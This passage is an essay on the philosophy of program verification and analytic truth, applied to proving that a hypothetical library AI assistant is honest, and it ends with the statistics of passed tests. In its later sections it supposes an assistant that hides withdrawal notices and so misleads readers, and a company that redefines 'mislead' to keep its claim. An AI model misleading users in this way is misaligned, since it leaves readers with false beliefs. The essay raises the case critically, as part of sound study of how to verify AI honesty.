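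A different argument in the same paper has held up better. People start with an informal idea of what they want, but a proof needs a formal specification, and the step from one to the other can't itself be a formal proof. That step is also hard for most real software. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. A letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), which the magazine printed that November, therefore distinguished bugs, where a program departs from its specification, from errors in the specification.

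The paper still draws objections. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach* that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a book of 46 classic papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had the wrong reason for doubting program verification. According to Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer held that mathematicians mostly publish sketches of proofs, and that the social process only helps them decide which sketches correspond to real ones. His own objection, in *Program verification* (1988), would apply even to a flawless proof that everyone had read. It goes roughly like this:

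1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee how a program will perform when a computer runs it.
2. A proof can be conclusive only about abstract things, such as numbers and algorithms.
3. A program that a computer can run is part of a physical system, and it makes things happen in that system.
4. We can know how a physical system will behave only through experience, and knowledge from experience is never certain.
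5. Therefore, no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Dijkstra's rules show that a program will set m to the larger of x and y as long as the comparison of x and y comes out right. A machine makes that comparison using voltages in a circuit, and a damaged circuit can make the machine run the wrong line. It would then display the wrong number even though the mathematics was still correct.

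We could add a premise, "This chip compares numbers correctly", and then deduce that this machine will show the larger number. But the premise needs evidence about the chip. Fetzer calls a proof that needs no such premise *absolute* verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems. A proof that does need one is *relative* verification, which applies to physical systems but isn't conclusive. He accused his opponents of using the word "program" for both the abstract algorithm and what runs on the machine, so that the certainty of a proof about the algorithm seemed to carry over to the machine.

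The paper's conclusion is more modest than its tone, and is compatible with proofs being very good evidence. Fetzer made this clear in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), a post to an internet discussion group. He accepted that proofs give "relative, inconclusive" evidence about performance. He thought they should be one of several ways of assessing software, but not the main one, and he wanted more testing where lives were at stake. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him for some time, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it".

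### The replies in *Communications*

Ten computer scientists, including Ardis and Basili, attacked step 1 in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They denied that anybody in the field had claimed an absolute guarantee, and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They added that the same argument would count against any analysis of a program's text, which covers most of theoretical computer science. In his response, Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and cited Hoare and Dijkstra as having made that claim. He also said that they had his conclusion wrong. He thought that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance, but he didn't think it was useless.

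Whether Hoare made the claim depends on which of his sentences one reads. The "exact science" passage looks like a clear case, but the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that Barwise and others had quoted it without the words "in any given environment". Rapaport's page also has a passage in which Hoare looks forward to proofs of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware, but says that even then "the reliability of the electronics" would limit confidence in the results. In a 1986 essay, he declared that computers are mathematical machines, then conceded that all the actual evidence was against his principles. McCarthy was also more cautious by 1989, when he allowed in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that the machine, its manual, the compiler or the verifier might be wrong. Fetzer's criticism did apply to the slogans, although the people who wrote them knew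 that hardware can fail.

Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap between mathematics and machine is too small to matter. A computer described in enough detail is made of logic gates, such as an AND gate, which should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A physical AND gate doesn't always do this, but it comes very close. They argued that denying any connection between the gate and the mathematical function would mean denying that physicists can use mathematics at all. They described verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Fetzer's argument makes proofs worthless, but accepting it means accepting step 4, because we know only from experience with gates that the gap is small.

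John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They thought advocates of verification had oversold it, and Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with people's reasons for believing it works. In their view, a proof provides evidence by showing that certain kinds of error can't occur, but nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) restates their point as the difference between a property of a program and what we know about that property, and adds that people still confuse the two.

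Two days earlier, on the same list, Ladkin had offered a short refutation of Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible. Suppose the specification is a logical truth, such as "The program prints a 7 or it doesn't". Every program on every machine meets this specification, and the proof takes one step. So we can prove that a real, running program meets at least one specification, whatever happens to the hardware.

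The example works because its specification forbids nothing, which also makes the specification useless. If a specification rules out something the hardware could physically do, the proof needs a premise that the hardware won't do it, and step 4 applies to that premise. Fetzer's conclusion therefore needs a small correction, but it still holds for any specification a user would care about.

### The model and the thing it models

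Barwise, a logician at Stanford, thought that most of the participants had confused a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. Mathematicians do this all the time while they work, because their intuitions about the real thing help them find theorems about the model. It does no harm as long as they remember at the end that the theorem is about the model. Barwise thought that Hoare's hopes and Fetzer's objection were both reasonable, but that the hopes were about models and the objection was about machines.

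A theorem about a model of a machine is also true of the machine to the extent that the model's important features match the machine's. Usually no one can prove that they match. People come to trust a model, such as one of satellite orbits, because its predictions keep coming true. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, since people design computers and know how they work. He concluded that program verification has the same limits as any other applied mathematics but is still a useful way to make programs more reliable.

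Barwise found the same fallacy in Fetzer's account of proof, which defined a proof as a sequence of formulas in which each one is given or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Barwise replied that this is the logicians' model of a proof, and that mathematicians were writing proofs for thousands of years before anyone invented it. For example, they often prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry. That is good reasoning, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

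Later writers have tried to clarify the vocabulary. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) uses "code" for what a machine executes and "program" for the mathematical object. He argues that a program always has an application context, even if nobody has written it down. In a blog post, the historian of computing Edgar Daylight complains that most verification researchers still write "program" when they mean some other representation of it, and that they haven't taken Fetzer's objection seriously.

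Barwise worried about more than the match between chip and model. Program verification starts from an algorithm somebody has already chosen, which may be wrong for the job. To prove that a whole computer system does what people need, we would also have to model its surroundings and its users, including what they want and believe about the program. Barwise thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. A proof that the library assistant doesn't mislead would need this kind of model, because whether a bestseller notice misleads someone depends on what she already believes about the book, and the code contains nothing about that.

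### When everything works and the result is still wrong

On this point Barwise drew on Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith's best-known example is from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Even working equipment could make this mistake, because the designers hadn't thought about the moon.

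Smith explains that every model must leave things out, because a model that included everything would be as hard to reason about as the world. But the computer acts in the world, where the things its designers left out still exist. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both with the same model in mind. If the model omits the moon, the proof can succeed and the system will still report missiles. Such proofs establish that two descriptions are consistent, so Smith thought "correct" was a misleading word for the result.

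This problem differs from Fetzer's. Better electronics would reduce the risk of a faulty comparison circuit, but they wouldn't have prevented the problem with the moon.

In Fetzer's 1990 discussion thread, Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued that a proof can sometimes do better than tests. He described an X-ray machine that had killed people by emitting too much power, and proposed putting a condition in front of the one routine that turns the power on, so that the program could never set the power above a fixed limit. This is a sensible guarantee by construction, much like Dijkstra's guards. But the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two of the lawsuits over the machine (the Therac-25), replied that it had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. The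 patients would have received an overdose even if Johnson's condition had held every time.

### When the machine and the specification disagree

Barwise compares program verification to applied mathematics in general, but a specification differs from a scientific theory because it is normative, meaning that it sets a standard for the thing it describes. The philosopher Raymond Turner explains this difference in *Specification* (2011). If a planet isn't where an astronomer's theory puts it, the theory is wrong, but if a program prints 6 where its specification requires 7, the program is wrong. The same sentence, such as "The output is the larger of the two inputs", could be a theory about a device that somebody dug up or a specification for a device that somebody is building. The difference is whether people correct the sentence or the device when the two don't match.

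A proof about a real machine contains sentences of both kinds, since the program's specification is a standard and the modelling assumptions are closer to a theory. One document can serve as both. For the company that makes a chip, the chip's manual is a specification, so a chip that compares numbers wrongly is faulty. For a programmer who uses the manual as a premise in a proof, it is a theory about the chip. The faulty chip makes that theory false, and her program will give the wrong answer even though the manufacturer is to blame.

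De Millo and colleagues noticed that when a program fails during development, the programmers sometimes correct the program and sometimes change the specification to fit what they have learned. They thought this unavoidable, but it means the program and the specification are no longer independent checks on each other. Suppose the library's specification required at least one record for every question, and the assistant sometimes left the screen empty. The librarians could repair the assistant, or decide that an empty screen is acceptable and rewrite the specification. The proof would then succeed, but it would establish less than they originally wanted.

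### Whether a proof checked by computer is a priori

People believe the original seL4 proof because a computer checked it. Nobody has read all 200,000 lines with the care that a mathematician gives to a theorem. The computer is a physical machine, which raises the question of whether people know even the theorem a priori, although it's mathematics.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that we know the four-colour theorem a posteriori. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the theorem in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and having a computer check them all, which took more than a thousand hours. Tymoczko held that a traditional proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the computer's part,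 so mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the machine and its program were reliable, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He separates what *enables* a person to have a belief from what *justifies* it. A mathematician uses her eyes to read a ten-page proof and her memory to keep track of the early steps. Her justification doesn't include a premise that her eyes and memory are reliable, although she would lose it if she found out they weren't. Burge thinks something similar is true when we learn from other people. We are entitled to accept what a rational source appears to tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, and seeing or hearing the words only gives us access to the message. He extends this to computers and argues that a person can sometimes learn a theorem from a machine and still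 know it a priori.

The weak point in Burge's account is the step from people to machines. We have a lot of evidence about how computers go wrong, and a careful user of a proof checker thinks about it. She may run the proof on a second machine, or prefer a checker with a small core that other people have examined. She seems more like Tymoczko's physicist than like someone who believes what a friend says. But mathematicians also check long calculations by hand for errors, and if such checking makes the four-colour theorem a posteriori, much of older mathematics may be too.

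This dispute matters less for program verification than one might expect. If Burge is right, we can know a priori that the mathematical description of seL4 meets its specification, but we still need experience to know that the description fits a particular computer, so Fetzer's argument is unaffected. If Tymoczko is right, we also need experience to trust the machine that checked the proof. In either case, how far to trust a verified system depends on how often its proofs and assumptions turn out to be wrong, and people have studied this.

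### Where the bugs were

A compiler translates the text that a programmer writes into instructions for a chip, so a bug in the compiler can make a correct program behave wrongly. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, ran each through several C compilers and looked for cases where the results differed. Their findings, as quoted in the lecture slides *Verified compilation*, included hundreds of previously unknown bugs, many of which made a compiler produce wrong code without any warning. In the popular compiler GCC, 25 of the bugs were serious enough to block a release.

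One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should. They found errors in CompCert, but outside the proof. Some were in the unverified stage that reads the programmer's text. Another came from CompCert's model of a chip, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. In about six years of processor time, they found no bugs in the CompCert stages that improve the code, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages.

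Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, for example to keep copies of the same data. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), reports 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. A typical problem was an assumption about the network. One system worked correctly only if no message arrived twice, but the method it used to send messages allows duplicates.

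The three systems were research prototypes, and the study was looking for faults at the edges of the proofs, so a total of sixteen bugs is not as poor a record as it may sound. The location of the bugs matters more for this debate. None were in the proved code, where some should have turned up if proof checkers often accepted bad proofs, as De Millo and colleagues feared. The findings fit better with Smith's worry about models and specifications, and with Fetzer's point that every such proof rests on premises about the world. Few of the bugs involved broken electronics, though. Most arose because one piece of software didn't behave as the proof about another piece assumed.

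Proofs also find bugs that people have missed. Klein and colleagues report that testing and several months of use had turned up 16 defects in seL4's C code before they started to verify it, and that verification then found another 144. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) explains why tests alone do badly here. Someone who drives a car around town can reasonably guess how it will handle a steep hill, but a program is more like a car that drives well and then explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Paulson, who was one of Fetzer's critics in 1989, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

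The seL4 project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, that the kernel's small amount of assembly code and its boot code are correct, that the kernel manages the chip's cache properly, and that other devices can't write to arbitrary locations in main memory. The confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover timing side channels. The first version of the proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but the project later removed this assumption for some chips by checking the compiled code against the C code.

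Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what the team still tests, and much of his answer followed from these limits. They test code that the proofs assume is correct, versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test code already proved correct, to check whether its interface is the one they intended.

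## The distinction between analytic and empirical truths, and its critics

Fetzer's argument about machines relied on a distinction between truths that people can establish by reasoning and truths that need evidence from experience. His opponents mostly accepted the distinction but disagreed about which kind of truth applies to a running program. Philosophers have tried to explain the distinction since the eighteenth century, often by saying that some sentences are true because of what their words mean. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that nobody had made sense of that explanation. If he was right, the contrast between a guarantee by construction and a test may be less sharp than it seems.

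### From Hume to Carnap

David Hume divided everything people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Anyone can discover a relation of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty, by thinking alone. An example of a matter of fact is that the sun will rise tomorrow. We expect it to rise because it always has, but we can imagine without contradiction that it won't.

Immanuel Kant called the two sides of a similar contrast "analytic" and "synthetic". In an analytic judgment, he wrote, the concept of the subject already contains the predicate. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because anyone who thinks of a body is already thinking of something that takes up space. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic because the thought of a body doesn't include weight. Kant also held that denying an analytic judgment leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy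 points out that this second description covers far more sentences than the first. For example, denying "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" leads to a contradiction because it involves denying that bachelors are unmarried, but the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the moon.

Kant thought that some a priori knowledge is synthetic. He argued, for example, that 7 + 5 = 12 is synthetic because the concept of 12 isn't contained in the concepts of 7, 5 and addition, and the mind has to put them together. So on his view, people can learn something from pure reasoning that wasn't already in their definitions.

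Gottlob Frege thought that Kant's talk of containment was too close to psychology. It also seems to miss some cases. Anyone who is an ancestor of an ancestor of Bob is an ancestor of Bob, and this looks true by meaning alone, but it isn't obvious that the thought of an ancestor contains it. Frege instead called a sentence analytic if we can derive it from logic and definitions. Later logicians explain his idea by replacing words. "All doctors who treat children are doctors" is a logical truth because it stays true whatever we put in place of "doctors", "treat" and "children", as in "All cats that chase mice are cats". "All paediatricians are doctors" isn't a logical truth, because the same procedure can turn it into "All mice are cats". But it is analytic in Frege's sense, because we get the logical truth back if we replace "paediatricians" with its definition, "doctors who treat children".

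Frege hoped to show that all of arithmetic is analytic. Bertrand Russell then found that one of Frege's axioms leads to a contradiction, because it requires a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Mathematicians repaired the theory with new axioms, but none seemed to follow from logic and definitions alone.

The logical positivists, including A. J. Ayer and Rudolf Carnap, wanted to explain how mathematicians can know anything without doing experiments. They appealed to convention rather than a special faculty of intuition. For example, deciding to use the word "schmuncle" for an unmarried uncle seems to make "A schmuncle is an uncle" true. Carnap proposed that scientists openly list such decisions as the "meaning postulates" of their language. The list could also include "Red is a colour", which is awkward for Frege because no definition seems to break "red" down into "colour"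 plus something else.

This would neatly explain guarantees by construction. We would know that copying assistants copy, just as we know that schmuncles are uncles, because somebody decided to use the words that way.

### Quine's circle

Quine criticized the use of "analytic" for sentences such as "No bachelor is married", which becomes the logical truth "No unmarried man is married" only when we replace "bachelor" with a synonym. He didn't object to logical truths themselves. To explain why sentences that depend on synonyms are analytic, we have to explain what makes two expressions synonyms, and Quine considered several attempts to do so.

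A dictionary's definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" can't be what gives the two expressions the same meaning. People who write dictionaries observe how others speak and report it, so their definition records a sameness of meaning that already existed. A scientist who makes an old word more precise is in a similar position, because her new definition has to agree with the old usage in the clear cases. Quine allowed one exception, which he called "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". When someone invents a symbol purely as an abbreviation, it means the same as the longer expression because its inventor created it for that purpose.

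Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if we can swap them in any sentence without making a true sentence false. In a simple language, this test is too weak. Suppose every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. Then we can swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" in sentences such as "Fido is a creature with a heart", although the two phrases differ in meaning. The test improves if the language includes the word "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart is a creature with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace the second "heart" with "kidney". However, "necessarily" rules out such swaps only if it means something like "it is analytic that", so anyone who uses the test must already understand "analytic", the word the test was supposed to explain.

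Carnap hoped to define analyticity more clearly in artificial languages, whose designers write down the rules. Quine imagined a rule that lists all the analytic sentences of such a language. The list shows which sentences are labeled "analytic" but not what they have in common, so the label could just as well be "K".

Quine raised a different problem for truth by convention in other papers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody can adopt them one by one. People would have to adopt a general rule, such as that every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is true. But getting from this rule to "If it is raining, then it is raining" requires reasoning from "every" to a particular case, which already takes logic. So it's hard to see how logic could have started as a convention.

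### Statements that face experience together

Some positivists held that a statement's meaning is the way experience would confirm or disconfirm it. An analytic statement would then be one that is confirmed whatever happens. Quine replied that a single statement usually cannot be confirmed or disconfirmed on its own, and that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body".

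Suppose a thermometer shows 40 degrees in a room that feels cold. We could conclude that the room is hot after all, but we could also conclude that someone calibrated the thermometer badly, or that a nearby lamp is heating it. In general, a hypothesis H leads to a prediction O only together with background assumptions A:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ) implies O.

If O is false, then at least one of H, A₁, ..., Aₙ is false, but we can't deduce which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already made this point about physics. Quine extended it to mathematics and logic, which physicists also use to derive their predictions.

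Quine concluded that we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, even if this means claiming that we hallucinated. He also concluded that we can give up any statement. Some people have proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by dropping the logical law that every statement is either true or false. Quine accepted that we would give up "There are brick houses on Elm Street" much sooner than a law of logic, because we prefer to disturb our beliefs as little as possible and a change to logic would disturb nearly all of them. But he thought the difference between the two statements was only one of degree.

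On this view, even stipulated definitions can later be revised or dropped. If Newton had simply defined "force" as mass times acceleration, physicists would still have judged his equation by how well the whole theory worked, and they could have dropped it later. Similarly, physicists once defined kinetic energy as half the mass times the square of the speed, but they changed the definition because of Einstein's theory of relativity.

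People often cite Einstein's replacement of Euclid's geometry as another case in which experience overturned mathematics, since Euclid's geometry had for centuries looked like a body of a priori truths about space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the history wrong, because mathematicians such as Gauss and Riemann had worked out other geometries in the nineteenth century without any experiments. In 1916, Einstein argued that one of them fits actual space and time better than Euclid's does, and only that claim is empirical.

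In a 1921 lecture, Einstein separated pure geometry, which follows from axioms, from practical geometry, which is about physical objects. In pure Euclidean geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If a surveyor measures a huge triangle very accurately and gets a different total, she has found that light rays don't behave like Euclid's straight lines, but the theorem is still true. Similarly, if a verified program misbehaved, we would keep the theorem about the program and give up the modelling assumption that connected it to the machine. Quine's supporters could reply that we can keep the theorem only because we no longer use it to predict anything about that machine.

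### Grice and Strawson's defence

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) points out that people who learn the words "analytic" and "synthetic" apply them in much the same way, even to sentences nobody taught them to classify, so they must be responding to some difference. Grice and Strawson conceded that philosophers could all be misled by the same bad theory, but thought Quine would need much more argument to show this.

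They also thought that Quine demanded too strict a definition. We can explain "morally wrong" only with related terms such as "blameworthy", but few people conclude that these words are meaningless. Rejecting synonymy would also mean that no two sentences ever have the same meaning. Nobody could then translate a sentence correctly, and it would be unclear whether sentences have meanings at all.

Grice and Strawson offered an informal explanation instead, based on the contrast between not believing someone and not understanding him. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We don't believe him, but if the child explains the theory and answers our questions, we have to admit that he was right. Now suppose he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. We don't know what he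 is claiming, and no child he could show us would make us agree.

Grice and Strawson's contrast also separates a claim about the library's machine from a claim that is true by definition. If someone reports that the machine on the front desk has displayed a sentence that isn't in any record, we may doubt it, but we know what we would have to see to believe it. If they report that a program that shows only copied records has shown something that isn't a copied record, we don't understand them.

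Quine accepted that a symbol invented to abbreviate a phrase can have the same meaning as that phrase. Grice and Strawson also argued that, if so, it makes sense to ask whether two existing words have the same meaning. They compared Quine to a man who says he understands how one thing can fit another if somebody made it to fit, but not otherwise.

Grice and Strawson accepted that we might give up any sentence, but they distinguished between admitting that a sentence was false and changing what its words mean. If people started to use "bachelor" for unmarried women as well, they would stop saying "All bachelors are men", but nobody would have discovered a mistake. Grice and Strawson allowed that in parts of science it may be pointless to ask which kind of change has happened.

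These arguments make it hard to believe that there is no distinction, but they don't show what the distinction is. Quine's own explanation, that sentences seem analytic when they are central to our beliefs, doesn't work very well. "There have been black dogs" is about as safe as a belief can be, but no one thinks it's true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" does seem true by definition, though hardly any of our other beliefs depend on it.

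### Putnam's trivial cases

Hilary Putnam agreed with much of Quine's picture but made an exception for words such as "bachelor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such words have only one criterion, which for "bachelor" is being an unmarried man. Scientific terms such as "kinetic energy" appear in many laws, so physicists can give up one of those laws, even one they once used as a definition, and still talk about the same thing. Putnam was therefore happy to call "All bachelors are unmarried" analytic, since little depended on it.

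Jerry Fodor objected that there are other ways to identify a bachelor, such as asking his friends. He suggested that what matters is that these depend on the basic one. The friends know that he is a bachelor only because they, or someone they talked to, know that he isn't married. But doctors could once recognise polio only by symptoms such as paralysis, and every other way of identifying it likewise depended on those symptoms. Yet "All polio cases exhibit paralysis" was never true by definition, and it turned out to be false.

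Even if Putnam's exception holds, it is unlikely to cover "honest", because we judge people's honesty in many ways, such as by whether they tell different people different things, what they leave out, and how they react when someone corrects them. As in the polio example, even if developers had only one test for honesty in AI systems, a high score on it wouldn't be what "honest" means.

### Understanding as a source of knowledge

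In *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Boghossian (1996) distinguishes two senses of "true by virtue of meaning". A sentence is *metaphysically* analytic if it owes its truth entirely to its meaning and not at all to the facts. It is *epistemically* analytic if understanding it is enough to justify someone in believing it.

Boghossian agrees with Quine that the metaphysical idea fails. For any sentence S,

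S is true if and only if, for some p, S means that p, and p.

The meaning of a sentence's words determines which claim it makes, but the sentence is true only if that claim holds. For instance, the claim made by "Either snow is white or it isn't" was true before anyone had a word for snow, so people couldn't have made it true by deciding what the sentence means.

Understanding may still sometimes justify a belief. Boghossian argued that Quine's case against epistemic analyticity works only if there are no definite facts about what words mean. Quine later defended the view that there are no such facts, but most philosophers reject it.

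Frege's method is one way that understanding a sentence might justify believing it. A person who knows that "paediatrician" means "doctor who treats children" replaces the word with its definition and sees that the resulting sentence is a truth of logic. This works only if she can know a priori both what her words mean and that the logic is sound. It also doesn't cover some sentences that seem a priori, such as "Whatever is red all over is not blue".

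Twenty years later, Boghossian was less optimistic. Timothy Williamson had denied that understanding a sentence ever requires accepting it. Boghossian's *Postscript* discusses one of Williamson's examples, "Anyone who knows something believes it". Most people agree with this sentence, but some experts on knowledge understand it perfectly well and think it's false. If both groups understand it equally well, we can't easily say that understanding justifies one group and not the other. Williamson's argument didn't fully convince Boghossian, but he gave up one of his own accounts for the related reason that people can't tell by introspection which of their habits of thought are part of a word's meaning.

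Boghossian still thought it fairly clear that a person whose understanding consists in knowing an explicit definition can infer the sentence from that definition. He called this a very special case, since we rarely understand words that way. But such cases are common in formal verification. The specification for the library assistant, A(q, D) ⊆ D, is built from explicit definitions, and engineers can work out what follows from it without settling how people understand ordinary words. To do the same for "honest", they would first have to write a definition.

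### Why the three labels aren't interchangeable

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers treated "a priori", "analytic" and "necessary" as labels for roughly the same truths. In the 1970s, Kripke and Putnam used examples such as the standard metre and water to show why this is a mistake.

In the metre example, "one metre" names a particular length rather than abbreviating "the length of the bar, whatever that might be". The bar could therefore have been longer than a metre, even though the person who used it to set the unit knows without measuring that it is one metre long. Conversely, "water is H₂O" is a necessary truth that people needed chemistry to discover.

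| Sentence | A priori? | Necessary? | Analytic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paediatricians are doctors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | Yes | Yes | Kant: no. Frege: yes |
| The standard bar is one metre long | Yes, on Kripke's view | No | Disputed |
| Water is H₂O | No | Yes | No |
| All paediatricians are rich | No | No | No |

Software has an equivalent of the standard metre bar. Engineers sometimes specify what programs should do by choosing one program, called a reference implementation, and declaring that whatever it does is correct. They then know a priori that the reference implementation is correct, although its programmers could have written it differently. They still have to run or study it to find out what it does.

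A neural network's scores are something like the water case. Once training has fixed the network's weights, the scores they give for a particular input are a mathematical fact, like the sum of 7 and 5. In practice, developers find out the scores by running the network on a computer. If Tymoczko was right about computer proofs, and Burge wrong, the developers' knowledge of this necessary fact is a posteriori. So we can't assume that everything people discover by testing could have been otherwise.

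### Honest by definition

Suppose the company that sells the library assistant defines "honest" as "answers only by copying records". The company can then argue:

1. The assistant answers only by copying records.
2. Whatever answers only by copying records is honest.
3. Therefore, the assistant is honest.

The proof about the code supports the first line, as long as the machine runs the code correctly. The second line is true by definition. The argument is valid, and no test of how readers react could refute it.

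But a librarian who reads "honest" in the company's brochure will take it in the ordinary sense, that the assistant says what it believes and doesn't try to mislead. In that sense, the second line is no longer true by definition. It might not even make sense, because a simple copying program probably has no beliefs to report. The librarian may care only whether readers are misled, and the example of the withdrawn diet book shows that they can be.

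Quine's substitution of the letter K helps here. If the company had to call its assistant "K" instead of "honest", the argument would prove that the assistant is K. The librarian would then ask why she should want a K assistant, and the company couldn't answer her from the definition.

The company might reply that it was only making a vague word precise. Scientists often do this, and Carnap called it explication. As Quine describes it, a good explication keeps the clear cases and changes only the unclear ones. The definition "copies a record" fails this test because it counts an assistant that always hides withdrawal notices as honest, even though such an assistant is fairly obviously misleading. We can test LawZero's definition of honesty for the Scientist AI, or anyone else's, in the same way, by looking for clear cases that it gets wrong.

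Boghossian draws a related distinction between words like "square" and words like "good". If someone says that, according to his concept, a square always has four sides, it makes no sense to ask whether his concept is the correct one. But we can sensibly ask that if he says that, according to his concept, the good always maximises happiness. Boghossian thinks the same question makes sense for normative words in general. "Honest" seems more like "good" than "square", because we use it partly to say how people ought to speak.

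Disputes about such words can have real consequences. In an Ontario court case about same-sex marriage, one philosopher testified that the meaning of "marriage" was tied to heterosexuality, and another testified that it wasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to raise the question of how any serious theory could settle who was right. A court would probably find the meaning of "honest" no easier to settle.

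Stipulated definitions are still useful, because a proof needs a precise property and "copies a record" is precise. But the company also has to support the claim that an assistant with this property will seldom leave readers with false beliefs, which requires a test with readers.

### What remains if Quine is right

Suppose a reader sees a sentence on the library's screen that isn't in any record. The proof and the assumptions about the machine together implied that this couldn't happen, so the librarians have to give up something they believed. They would probably first suspect that someone had edited the database at the wrong moment, then that the display or the compiler was faulty. If they found nothing, they would look for a mistake in the proof. They would hardly consider giving up a law of logic. But if their only evidence that the assistant doesn't mislead people was a five-hundred-question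 test, a few dozen complaints might be enough to make them drop the claim.

On Quine's view, the two claims differ in what we would give up and how soon. This is a difference of degree, but it can be very large, and engineers could work with it. It would also give them a good reason to write down their assumptions, as the seL4 team does, because when something goes wrong they will want to know what else could be at fault.

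But a difference in kind remains, and it doesn't depend on analytic truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Quine and others changed the meaning of "a priori". Kant used it for beliefs justified without experience, while Quine used it for beliefs that no experience could ever make us give up. A belief can be a priori in Kant's sense and still be open to revision, like a theorem whose proof turns out to have a gap. A guarantee by construction needs to be a priori only in Kant's sense, so people might still have to withdraw it.

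Quine would say that the proof's reasoning gets its support from the success of science as a whole. Perhaps it does, but so does the arithmetic the librarians use to count misled readers. Both methods depend on logic and arithmetic, so that dependence can't distinguish them. The test also requires observations of how this assistant behaves and a reason to think that future questions will be like the five hundred tested. The proof already covers every question, although applying it to the machine on the desk requires evidence about that machine.

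Quine remarked that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough elsewhere, and companies might do this. Suppose readers complain that the assistant hides withdrawal notices, and the company replies that leaving out a record doesn't count as misleading. The company has kept its sentence "The assistant does not mislead" by changing what "mislead" means. Grice and Strawson would say that it has changed a concept instead of answering the complaint, and the readers can still ask whether the assistant misleads people in the sense they had in mind.

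## What testing can establish

The librarians can't prove that their assistant avoids misleading people, so they have to test it. Statisticians can calculate quite precisely how strong a conclusion a run of passed tests supports, if certain assumptions hold.

### Three thousand questions without a failure

Suppose the librarians ask the assistant 3,000 questions, and no reader comes away with a false belief. Let p be the probability that the assistant misleads a reader on a question chosen at random. The probability that it misleads no one on n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. If p were one in a hundred, the probability of a perfect run of 3,000 would be less than one in a trillion, so the librarians can dismiss that possibility. But a perfect run would be almost certain if p were one in a million, so they can't tell from the test whether p is one in a million or zero.

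Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would make a perfect run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If a model answers 3,000 independent questions without a failure, the bound is about one in a thousand.

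The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above one in a thousand, the assistant would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. The probability that the rate is below one in a thousand also depends on how likely the librarians thought a rate that low was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A bound of one in a thousand may be good enough for a library, though if readers ask 200 questions a day, it still allows for one misled reader every five days. If the assistant had failed once in the test, the bound would have been about 4.7/n, and the librarians couldn't get back to 3/n just by fixing the fault, because a fix can introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

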